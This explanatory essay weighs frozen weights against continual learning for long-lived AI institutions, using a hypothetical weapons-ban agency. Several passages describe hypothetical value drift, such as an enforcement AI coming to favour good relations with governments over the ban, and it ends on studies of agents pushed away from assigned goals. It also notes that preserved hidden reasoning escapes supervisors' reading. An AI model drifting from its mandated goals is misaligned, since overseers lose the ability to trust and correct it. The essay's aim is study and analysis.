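# Frozen weights versus continual learning in AI institutions meant to keep their goals

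## Why does an institution run by AI have to choose between fixed goals and learning?

An AI institution is an organisation, such as a state, a company or an agency, in which AI systems do the essential work. Its founders may want it to be goal-stable, meaning very likely to keep pursuing the same goals for a very long time. For example, a group of governments might ban a class of weapons and set up an AI agency to enforce the ban for the next three hundred years. The agency's AI systems would read inspection reports, track the trade in ingredients, choose which factories to visit and order seizures. The obvious way to keep the agency's goals stable is to build AI systems with the right goals, test them thoroughly and then never change them.

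But the weapons will change. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members, came into force in 1997 with lists of chemicals that its members must declare and open to verification. Nobody added a chemical to those lists for 22 years. In November 2019, after a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents, poisoned a former Russian spy and others in two British towns, the members agreed to add the Novichoks and a class of agents known as carbamates to the most tightly restricted list. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* describes this as the treaty's first modification, and a difficult one to negotiate. Chemistry World counted five new families of compounds. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

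The treaty's purpose stayed the same, but the knowledge inspectors needed to serve it changed. An agency whose AI systems had learned nothing since 1997 would have kept its goal but become less and less useful, because it would have gone on checking for the chemicals of 1997. An agency that keeps learning avoids this problem, but learning alters the same systems that hold its goal, so the founders have no guarantee that it will change only what those systems know about chemistry.

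### Weights, context and memory

A present-day AI system is built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output. The numbers inside the network that determine how it does so are called weights. The developer sets them through training, which means running the network on a vast number of examples, or scoring its attempts at tasks, while an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the outputs improve. The rules of grammar, the facts of chemistry and a reluctance to help poisoners all end up as patterns in the weights, without anyone writing them in one by one.

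A trained model also works from its context, which is the text and other input available to it when it produces an answer, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any supplied documents. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models tested in *You don't need long context* (2026) have room for between 200,000 and 1 million tokens, and even 200,000 is more than most novels. The system can save information that does not fit, or that has to outlast a single conversation, in external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases outside the weights. It can later read this information back into its context. The weapons agency might keep a file on every shipping company it has investigated.

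Developers today mostly keep training and use separate. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez describes the usual sequence as training the model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. A model's weights are the numbers set in training, and they are frozen if nobody changes them after the model goes into use. A chatbot that recalls a user's name from last week has looked the name up and put it in the context, without changing its weights. A weight update is any change to the weights, whether through fine-tuning (a further round of training, usually on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or direct editing.

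Barez points out that a safety test of a frozen model stays valid for as long as the model stays the same. But the model also stops learning, which he illustrates with an invented coding assistant. It repeats a mistake on a user's code after the user has corrected it a hundred times, and because it was trained in January, it does not know the software libraries that came out in March. For the weapons agency, that gap would be three centuries instead of two months.

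A system's values are what it is disposed to pursue, protect or refuse across situations, as distinct from what it believes. Reading about a new nerve agent changes an enforcement system's beliefs, but its values would have changed if it were no longer disposed to prevent anyone from manufacturing it. Value drift is a change in a system's values that its institution did not intend and would not endorse. If the member states vote to exempt defensive research and the agency's systems follow suit, that is a policy change, not drift.

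### The case for institutions that last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI institutions could keep their goals stable. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, people could store very detailed specifications of goals without losing any information. With enough investment, people could also build institutions that would competently pursue those goals until something external stopped them or the goals themselves called for stopping. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and armed it to defend itself, they argue, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. One of their examples of a goal someone might preserve this way is a ban on certain weapons of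 mass destruction.

The historical record looks bad for any such claim. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues respond by examining why states have failed to keep their character: outsiders intervene, leaders die and their successors think differently, new technologies favour new values, and supporters turn against the regime. AI systems, by contrast, do not age, an institution can keep copies of them in many places, and an army of AI systems that share the institution's goals would not mount a coup. But ageing matters less than one might expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which estimates that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged. They conclude only that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability, which seems right.

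An institution run by AI does not need superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Human-level systems would be enough, since humans already administer states as large as China and the AI systems would be at least as good at each task. Stopping at human level also makes it easier to give the systems the intended goals in the first place, which researchers call alignment, because the institution would never have to align a system much more capable than those checking it. A dominant institution could forbid rival AI systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to build and inspect. The systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly. An agency that stops every flagrant use of a banned weapon has done most of its job, even if it settles some borderline cases differently than its founders would have.

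The argument still rests on large assumptions. The authors say that nobody has yet solved alignment, and they cite several arguments that it could be very hard. They expect even the easier version of the problem to be solved only with enough time and investment. An institution would also need uncontested military and economic dominance to last for the longest time spans. The philosopher William MacAskill, who restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), relaxes this last condition. He suggests that a single country could fix its own constitution in this way, and that two countries could bind themselves by a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. A weapons ban would fit the treaty version well, and its survival would then depend on the balance of power between the parties as well as on the agency.

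*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and his co-authors, argues that AI institutions that keep their goals are feasible. It discusses only briefly whether anyone will build one, and it does not claim that doing so would be good. One commenter on the forum version objected that feasibility means little without knowing what would be lost. If the only way to fix an institution's goals threw away 99% of the value the future could have had, the commenter wrote, that loss would be the more important fact. The commenter then partly withdrew the objection because other readers might still doubt the feasibility. But the objection is central for an institution deciding whether to let its systems learn, because fixing its goals may take away its ability to pursue them.

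The authors are surer of some steps than others. They regard the preservation of information and the defence against disruption as solid. They are less certain about alignment and the prevention of drift, because they know of no credible objection to total stability but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. Giving up growth and new technology would make changes of values quite easy to avoid, but it would also leave the institution with hardly anything to learn.

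### What error correction can and cannot protect

The solid part of the argument rests on digital error correction, a set of methods for storing and processing data so that small hardware faults do not accumulate. The simplest method is repetition. Suppose a computer stores one bit, a 0 or a 1, in five copies, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The computer reads all five and goes with the majority. To get a false answer, at least three copies must fail together. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance of exactly three failures is

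$$10 \times 0.01^3 \times 0.99^2 \approx 0.0000098,$$

and the cases with four or five failures add almost nothing. The majority is wrong about once in 100,000 times, where a single copy is wrong once in 100. Three copies would give an error about once in 3,400 times and seven about once in 2.9 million. Each extra pair of copies costs the same and divides the risk by a large factor.

Regular repair makes this protection last longer. In the *AGI and Lock-in* discussion, Finnveden considered how to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. He assumed that ordinary computer memory fails at a rate of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day, and that the machine resets every copy of a bit to the majority value once a day. With one copy, a given bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years. With three copies, nearly every bit survives, but the petabyte as a whole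 probably still picks up about a million errors. With five, the entire petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Guarding against earthquakes and careless staff also calls for keeping the whole arrangement at five separate sites and replacing any site that fails within a day, which makes 25 copies in all. A civilisation could easily keep that many copies of the few files that define its goals, though doing so for all its data would be hard.

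Computation can have the same protection as storage. Engineers split a calculation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and pass the most common result on to the next part. For a calculation of $w$ steps, the number of copies only needs to grow in proportion to $\log w$, so the total work grows as $w \log w$, which is practical even for an enormous calculation.

All these methods assume that the data are digital and that faults are independent. A meteor that hits the computer would damage all five copies at once, so the copies should be kept in different places. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that, with this precaution, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could erase the stored goals. The calculation supports their conclusion. A set of weights is a digital file, so keeping it exactly the same for a million years is a maintenance problem.

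An AI can drift from its goal even if the file recording that goal stays intact. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that error correction protects the storage of data and the execution of programs, but not against unpredictable changes that come from "correct processing of data". For example, an enforcement AI that updates its weights as it works might handle thousands of disputes with governments over some decades. If governments withhold cooperation for years after surprise inspections, the system might start giving notice, sensibly at first. After many small adjustments, it might protect its good relations with governments at the expense of the ban. Error correction would not prevent this, because no bit would have flipped. Five chips running the same update would produce the same new weights, and the majority vote would confirm them.

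If a system stored its goals separately from what it learned, for instance as an explicit formula that scores outcomes, error correction on the goals would be enough to keep them fixed. Finnveden and colleagues allow that someone may design AGI like this, but point out that humans, their only example of general intelligence, seem to spread their values over many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Barez notes that current neural networks also lack this separation, since a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as its abilities. Even goals stored separately would have to be defined using concepts such as "weapon", and what the system learns may change what those concepts mean to it.

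Bad reasoning can do similar damage even when the hardware works correctly. A commenter on the forum version imagined a civilisation devoted to maximising pleasure, in which an AI finds an apparently convincing argument for a more efficient way to produce it. The argument exploits a flaw shared by all the civilisation's AI systems, and they start producing something else instead. Preventing this would require a filter that catches every such argument, and the commenter could not see how anyone would design one. A reply from the authors' side broadly agreed. It said that a civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values faces an open question about how reliable its thinking is, but can improve its chances by repeating the reasoning under different conditions and having many reviewers check it.

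A sufficiently powerful institution could avoid the choice by stopping the world from changing. If it halts philosophy, technology and social change, its AI systems will meet no situation that their original values cannot judge, and they will have little need to learn. The authors mention this option as an extreme, and note that an institution that halts technology too early may never be able to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. An ordinary enforcement agency could not do this, since it has no authority over the world's chemists. For institutions that must go on learning, the authors propose procedures such as resets, supervision and votes among copies, and think it more likely than not that these could practically eliminate any unwanted internal drift. MacAskill likewise expects AI systems that update their weights as they learn, and would have the institution reload the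 original AI to check on them. Both accounts use the stored original as a standard for judging systems that have since changed.

### Four kinds of system, and what each one keeps

"Learning" has so far meant several different things, and it matters a great deal which of them the weapons agency allows. Continual learning, in the broad sense, is lasting adaptation to experience during use, whether the system stores what it learns in its weights or in external memory. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen system with three levels of continual learning, numbered CL1 to CL3. Its unit is the session, a stretch of interaction within one context, made up of turns.

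| Case | What changes during use | What persists |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Nothing passes from one query to the next |
| In-context (CL1) | The context | Information carries over from turn to turn and is gone when the session ends |
| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store | The store carries over from session to session, while the weights stay fixed |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights, or other parameters of the system | The altered parameters carry over from session to session |

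Suppose an inspector tells the enforcement AI that a factory has changed its name. A frozen system loses the correction by the next query. An in-context system uses it until the session closes. A storage-based system writes it to a file, where any session that opens the file can still find it next year. In a parameter-based system, the correction becomes part of the network. It may then be available everywhere without being looked up, but it is much harder to remove. Barez notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

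A real system can combine the levels. The agency could also give each regional office its own store, or even its own changing weights, or it could pool everything in one central model. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude single rounds of fine-tuning and the release of new versions from their scheme, because these are deliberate acts and not automatic adaptation to experience. An agency that retrained its model every ten years and froze it in between would change its weights thirty times in three centuries, but it would not count as a parameter-based learner.

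The authors' notation makes plain why frozen weights and a frozen system are different things. They give each system an internal state, $z_{s,t}$, after turn $t$ of session $s$. The state can include the weights, past inputs and outputs, stored memories and other features. After each exchange an update rule, here written $U$, produces a new state from the old one, the input $x$, the system's output $y$ and the feedback $r$ from its surroundings:

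$$z_{\text{new}} = U(z_{\text{old}}, x, y, r).$$

The system draws its next output from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$, which depends on both the current state $z_{s,t}$ and the question $x$. Only a frozen system keeps the same state, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$, at every turn of every session, so it always draws its answers to a given question from the same distribution.

The state can be split into the weights $\theta$, the context $c$ and the external memory $m$. Freezing the weights holds $\theta$ constant but leaves $c$ and $m$ free to change. Two regional offices of the weapons agency could run identical copies of the same model and, after ten years of different case files, give different answers to the same question about a factory. The agency often wants this, since one office knows something that the other does not. But the mathematics does not limit which aspects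 of behaviour the case files can affect. A test of the weights with an empty memory was done in the state $z_{0,0}$, and neither office is still in that state.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also separate the aspects of a system that may change. Capabilities are what it can do. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as how honest it is and what it refuses, and values would show here. They treat factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record, as a further influence on behaviour in particular situations. The founders of the weapons agency would like knowledge and capabilities to grow for three hundred years while the propensities that express the ban stay the same. Whether this is possible depends on three questions. Can a system with frozen weights learn enough through its context and external memory to cope with a world its training never covered? Do its values stay the same while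 everything around the weights changes? If the weights have to change as well, can anyone confine the change to knowledge and capabilities?

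## How well can an AI with frozen weights keep up with a changing world?

A model's training text ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and its weights contain nothing about what happened afterwards. A commenter on HunterJay's essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gave the cutoff of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as May 2025, less than a year before the comment. The developer narrows this gap again with each new release. If an agency never changed its weights, the gap would keep growing, and nothing in the weights would mark which facts were out of date.

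Even a model trained on data up to yesterday would have gaps in its knowledge. ByteDance's AI research team explains in *EdgeBench* (2026) that training data leave out private records and internal tools, and usually also the trial and error by which experts reach their results.

### What an outdated model costs

Forecasting is a good way to measure how much accuracy frozen weights lose, because engineers predict the same quantity every year and later learn the true value. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) includes such a comparison for district heating, in which a central plant pipes heat to many buildings. From 2021 to 2024, some forecasting models stayed fixed while others were retrained whenever a statistical test detected a change in the data. The error was roughly the typical miss as a percentage of average heat demand. Averaged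 over eight kinds of model, retraining reduced the error in every year. The relative improvement grew steadily from 4.4% at the start to 13.9% in 2023, when retraining cut the error from 22.85% to 19.67%. Retraining the whole set of models took about three minutes.

These are small models that do one job, so the percentages are weak evidence about large language models, but the gap probably widens with time for those too. The decline can also be sudden. In *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026), a neural network that monitored an industrial process worked well in January and failed between 7 and 10 April.

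Updating a model does not always help. Two of the eight kinds of heating model got worse after retraining. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested several ways of updating the planning software of self-driving cars in simulations where the car's choices affect what happens next. None of these methods measurably improved the driving, and several made it worse.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, uses "learning debt" for the gap between a continuously updated model's beliefs and the frozen one's. His rule is to retrain when the expected cost of a stale model exceeds the cost of intervening. For a heating company, intervening takes a few minutes of computing. For an institution that wants to keep its goals, it also risks changing the model's values, and nobody knows how to quantify that risk. A cautious institution will therefore let its learning debt grow much larger than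 a heating company would.

Freezing also preserves flaws. Suppose a smuggler discovers that the enforcement AI overlooks a chemical whenever the paperwork describes it as a cleaning agent. Every office runs the same weights, so the trick works in all of them, and it will still work next year. The agency can add a warning to the AI's context or have a separate program check such paperwork. Both may help, but the underlying weakness stays in the weights, so the agency has to discover and block each new version of the trick.

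### How a frozen model takes in new information

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it runs a forward pass, which sends the input through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. An operation called attention lets the calculation at one place in the text draw on earlier places. The weights stay the same throughout, but the layers' outputs depend on everything in the context, so a frozen model can do something its training never covered. For example, if an inspector pastes in a page that defines a new class of nerve agents, with three correctly labelled examples, the model can often label a fourth compound. Researchers call this in-context learning. Knowledge gained this way disappears before the next conversation, as MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains.

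Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, compares an AI with frozen weights to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. People with this condition cope by writing things down and rereading them. Developers have given AI systems similar aids, which run on the harness, the ordinary software that supplies a model's input and carries out its actions.

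An archive of inspection reports soon becomes too large to fit in any context, so the harness has to search it and choose what to include. In the usual version of retrieval-augmented generation, the harness first cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and copies them into the context next to the question, where the model can use them to answer.

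The model can also write notes for its own later use. HunterJay describes two kinds. Short memories, such as a company's preference for German, stay in the context permanently. Longer records of what the model did and learned go on disk, and the model opens them when needed. Coding agents already load a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. Some systems add skill files, folders of instructions and resources that the model opens only for a particular kind of task.

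A long job can fill the model's context before the work is finished. The model then writes a summary, drops most of the original text and continues from the summary. This step, called compaction, can reduce hours of work to a few thousand tokens. According to Knoche, a good summary keeps the main decisions, the changes to files and the remaining tasks.

People can also correct stored knowledge directly. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) applies this to factory inspection. The system compares each new image with a stored bank of examples of normal products, so a new component or a change in lighting can make good products look faulty. A worker who knows the product can correct the bank without retraining the system or needing expertise in machine learning.

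### One changed regulation, from publication to answer

Suppose that on 3 March the treaty's members publish an amendment that adds a family of solvents to the list of controlled chemicals, effective 1 September. The agency froze its model years earlier. On 10 October an inspector asks whether a factory has to declare forty drums of one of these solvents.

The model can retrieve the amendment only after somebody adds it to the archive. Such gaps occur in practice. The plant team that runs *SuSi-RAG* (2026), a system that answers maintenance questions on a Bosch production line, tracks questions for which its store contains no relevant past problem.

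The harness then cuts the amendment into passages, which may separate the names of the solvents from the starting date. To answer the inspector's question, the harness has to find both. The drums may carry a trade name that the amendment never uses, and the old list, copied into hundreds of past reports, may match the question better than the new one. Models that browse a set of notes have a similar problem. *Agent memory as a file format* describes models that miss the relevant page because its title does not look promising, and that read irrelevant pages that make their answers worse.

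If retrieval returns the right passages, the model has the old rule in its weights and the new one in its context. It should follow the amendment here, but not every retrieved passage should override what it learned in training. Some models handle this better than others. HunterJay found that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up stored notes in conversations where they did not belong.

Suppose the model correctly tells the inspector that the factory must declare the drums, and writes a note saying so. But in July it wrote another note, correct at the time, that the same solvent needs no declaration. Unless somebody deletes the July note, a later session may read that one instead. If the investigation runs for weeks, compaction may keep the new rule but lose its starting date. The model may then accuse the factory of hiding a delivery that arrived in August, before the rule took effect.

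Small failures add up along such a chain. If loading, cutting, finding, reading, note-keeping and summarising each worked 98% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work $0.98^6 \approx 89\%$ of the time.

The Bosch system gives some idea of real performance. By April 2026 *SuSi-RAG* had given 10,664 answers in 8,034 sessions. Users flagged 529, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, so the true error rate may be higher. The system is useful, and the plant keeps extending its store as gaps show up. But a mechanic who follows bad advice will often notice that the machine still does not run, whereas if the enforcement AI wrongly clears forty drums, the agency may not find out for years.

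### Learning from experience

Amendments reach the agency's systems already written, but the systems would also have to learn things that nobody has written down, such as which excuses tend to precede a cover-up. Researchers test this kind of learning by giving a model an unfamiliar task many times and letting it take notes.

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models improve at Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played up to 30 times. They had the rulebook, could keep notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores did not improve. Newer models did better than those of a year earlier, but only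 because they started higher.

In this game, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and so gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play gets 5.3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue a round and got 7.7 rounds, and they did not learn to take less. They also tried few of the available decks, although the best deck may score twice as much as the worst. The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, though a later, more explicit guide helped more. These results suggest that the models were poor both at working out lessons and at applying lessons they were given.

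Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now separates learning from starting ability. A model plays ten games, and its learning score is the better of its last two scores minus the better score from a run of only two games. In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three.

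These gains are real learning across games, but they are too small to explain the whole rise in scores. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI paid human testers a bonus for completing 10 or more objectives, a level it labelled "better than AI". After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, leading models beat the median human on average and occasionally matched the best human, who completed all 21. Most of that rise probably came from better play from the start. Part of Astra's improvement came from one card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI has since banned it to keep the test informative.

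More practice and a larger context did not reliably help. Runs of 18 games gave little improvement over runs of ten, so Epoch AI stopped doing them. Letting the context grow much larger before compaction raised Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.5's by 13.3. The outside auditor Generality Labs found that models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. It suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure. An institution has no reason to follow that restriction and could require its AI to reorganise its notes.

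How much a frozen model can learn also depends on what its harness keeps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on Astra under two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other, built around OpenAI's own features, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compacts the record when it gets long.

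| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The weights are the same in both columns. With the standard harness, Astra needed a lot of reasoning to make up for the earlier reasoning it had lost, and it still failed more than a third of the test. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, the amount of effort made little difference. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A frozen model's low score can therefore be due more to poor record-keeping around the model than to the limits of its weights.

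ARC Prize can read the notes Astra writes under the standard harness, but not the reasoning that the other harness preserves. If the weapons agency wants human supervisors to read everything its systems remember, it might therefore have to accept worse performance. The games are also simpler than the agency's work. They have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize points out, while a smuggler changes tactics after getting caught.

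*EdgeBench* comes closer to ordinary work. It consists of 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, mathematics and games. Each gives the model at least 12 hours, during which it can test its work and submit attempts to a hidden judge that returns feedback. Human experts put an average of 57 hours into each task. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far, $S$, rose with time $t$ along the curve

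$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the model has reached half of it, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. If $\beta$ were 1, a model would reach half the ceiling at $t_{\text{mid}}$, two-thirds at twice that time and four-fifths at four times.

ByteDance's team derives the curve by treating a task as a network of partial successes, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. Let $x$ be the share of the achievable score that the model already has. Progress needs something to build on, which is $x$, and something left to gain, which is $1-x$. If later steps also take proportionally more searching, progress depends on the logarithm of time:

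$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta x(1-x).$$

Solving this gives the curve above. The fit is very close, but several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the data don't show that this explanation is right. Whatever the explanation, the scores clearly flatten over time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

A model's best score so far can never fall, and lucky guesses would raise it even if the model learned nothing. The team tested for this on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run. When the team split the same 12 hours into six two-hour attempts, wiped everything between them and kept the best result, the model scored 36.1. The 6.9-point difference comes from experience. The model also did better with a context of 1 million tokens than with 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. It could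 save files in both cases, so notes did not fully replace having the original material in context.

Newer models learn faster. *EdgeBench* measured this on 18 tasks where all the models made similar first attempts, so that later gains would reflect learning more than prior knowledge. The gain over two hours rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across the leading models, it doubled roughly every three months. A frozen institution would keep whatever ability to learn its model had when it was frozen, while its opponents could switch to models that learn faster.

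The tests also cover only short periods. The longest runs in EdgeBench lasted 72 hours, and ten games of Earthborne Rangers take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours. Both tests give quick, accurate feedback. The agency's systems would have to learn over decades from feedback that is late and sometimes false.

### Can written memory replace changes to the weights?

HunterJay thinks an AI with frozen weights can keep up with a changing world for most practical purposes. He argues that a model that writes good memories and documentation will work as though it had learned on the job, because the next copy begins with everything it needs to know. Models often write poor notes today because it is hard to work out what a fresh copy would not know and then put it in as few words as possible. Developers could train this skill by having one copy write notes, giving them to other copies for further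 tasks, and rewarding the combined result with a penalty for length. HunterJay has not tested this training method but is fairly confident of the main claim.

The essay includes a calculation that matters a great deal here. Take a model with room for 1 million tokens, and reserve half of that for the task at hand. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent memories for each, the other half fills up in

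$$\frac{500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}.$$

HunterJay does not see this as a problem, because by then the developer will have released a better model that can compress the old memories and may have a larger context. With shorter notes of 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

An institution that never replaces its model does not get this relief. Spread over three hundred years, 500,000 tokens come to fewer than five tokens a day, or about three or four words. The agency would have to put almost everything it learned into documentation on disk, and its systems would have to find the right page among three centuries of records each time they needed it. The permanent memories could be little more than an index. HunterJay's argument therefore supports freezing a model between regular replacements better than it supports freezing one for good. HunterJay also expects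 real gains in intelligence to come only from the next generation of models.

In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a model's real understanding has to be in its weights. He imagines training a model on data with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He strongly predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the textbooks.

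Byrnes bases his argument on the forward pass. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another, so a person cannot understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. A model that was never trained on any of these concepts has to work through all of them in the fixed number of layers between reading the context and producing the next token. It can write notes for itself, but for the next token the same unchanged weights have to process the textbooks and the notes from scratch. Weeks of study change a human student's brain, so a sentence that was gibberish to her in the first week is readable in the fourth. Byrnes says her finished notes would not help much if she could send them back to her earlier self.

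A commenter disagreed with Byrnes, arguing that notes can carry results from the last layers of one pass back to the first layers of the next. Once the model had worked out what a matrix is, it could write an explanation suited to the way it processes text and build on that in later passes. Training by reward could teach it to write such explanations and to try a different one when the first fails. Byrnes replied that good textbooks already contain good explanations, and that he doubts any text could get a model that has never seen linear algebra to understand eigenvectors in a single pass. The commenter conceded that current models would fail this test and became somewhat less confident about future ones, but still thought success plausible. He added that AI systems might not need to learn new concepts this deeply to automate AI research, because plenty of easy discoveries can still be made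 with existing concepts.

Knoche takes a position between the two. He accepts that better notes and longer contexts might be enough for any practical purpose, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping wings. But he suspects that in-context learning only recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones. He reports an experiment from *Nested Learning*, a paper by Google researchers, in which models learned two little-documented languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their context. The ordinary model lost much of the first language after learning the second. Models with added layers that update their own weights during use retained more, and the best nearly matched the result for learning one language alone. He thinks such methods could reach leading models sooner than most people expect, which is the "overhang" of his title.

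That experiment used small models, so it may underestimate what large ones can do with text alone. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against Byrnes's view. With its weights frozen, Astra invented a compact notation for the mechanics of each game, wrote its plans in it and used it in later steps. But ARC Prize designs the games to require only very basic prior knowledge, so a player can grasp a game's rules without learning a long series of new concepts that build on each other. Nobody has shown a frozen model learning such a series.

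The weapons agency could learn much of what it needs to without retraining its model. The Novichoks were added to the treaty's list in 2019, but chemists already knew that branch of chemistry well in 1997. A frozen model could take in an amendment like that as text. A weapon based on science that did not exist at the model's cutoff would be harder to learn about this way, and several could appear in three hundred years.

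Running Byrnes's thought experiment with a suitable comparison could settle much of the dispute. Linear algebra is an awkward field to remove, because much of modern science depends on it and would have to go too, which could cripple the model for unrelated reasons. A narrower field with several layers of concepts would work better. Researchers would train a model without that field and make two copies. One would stay frozen but have the textbooks, unlimited notes and weeks to study. The other would be trained on the same textbooks. Both would then face new problems that the textbooks do not solve. If the frozen copy did as well as the retrained one, HunterJay's view would have passed its hardest test, and the agency could keep its model for as long as retrieval kept working. If only the retrained copy succeeded, an agency with a frozen model would fall behind whenever a new science became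 important to its work, however good its notes were. If both failed, the result would be inconclusive, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a stronger model.

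## Do frozen weights keep an AI's values fixed?

The better a frozen model learns from its notes, the more its notes determine what it does. If two of the weapons agency's offices run identical weights but have different case files, one may announce its inspections while the other does not. The offices may differ only in their beliefs about what works, or the one that announces its visits may have come to put good relations ahead of the ban. Its decisions alone would not show whether its goals had changed.

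### Three meanings of "fixed"

A founder who asks for fixed values might mean that the weights should never change. Freezing guarantees this by definition, and anyone can check it by comparing the weights file in use with the stored original.

Another founder might mean that the system always responds in the same way to the same input. Freezing comes close to this. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model, given a certain case file, orders a seizure 97% of the time and asks for more evidence the other 3%. Freezing keeps those percentages constant as long as the inputs match completely, including every note that the harness retrieves. But if 1,000 factories had identical inputs, about 30 would still get the milder answer.

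Most founders would want a stronger guarantee that the system will still pursue the ban after fifty years of work. Freezing the weights cannot provide this, because the model's answers also depend on the notes and case files in its context, which keep changing. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system also influences its own later inputs, since people react to what it does and it often chooses what to look at next. For example, an office that announces its visits will meet more cooperation and find fewer violations. It will then record in its notes that announcing visits works well, and announce more of them.

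The agency wants conduct to change when new weapons appear, so a change in conduct alone does not show value drift. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving an agent an explicit goal and measuring how far its actions depart from that goal.

### Goal drift in long runs

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a portfolio at an invented financial firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent could buy stocks that served this goal or stocks that served a competing one, such as profit. Emails from stakeholders and news about more successful rivals pushed it towards the competing goal but contained no order to switch.

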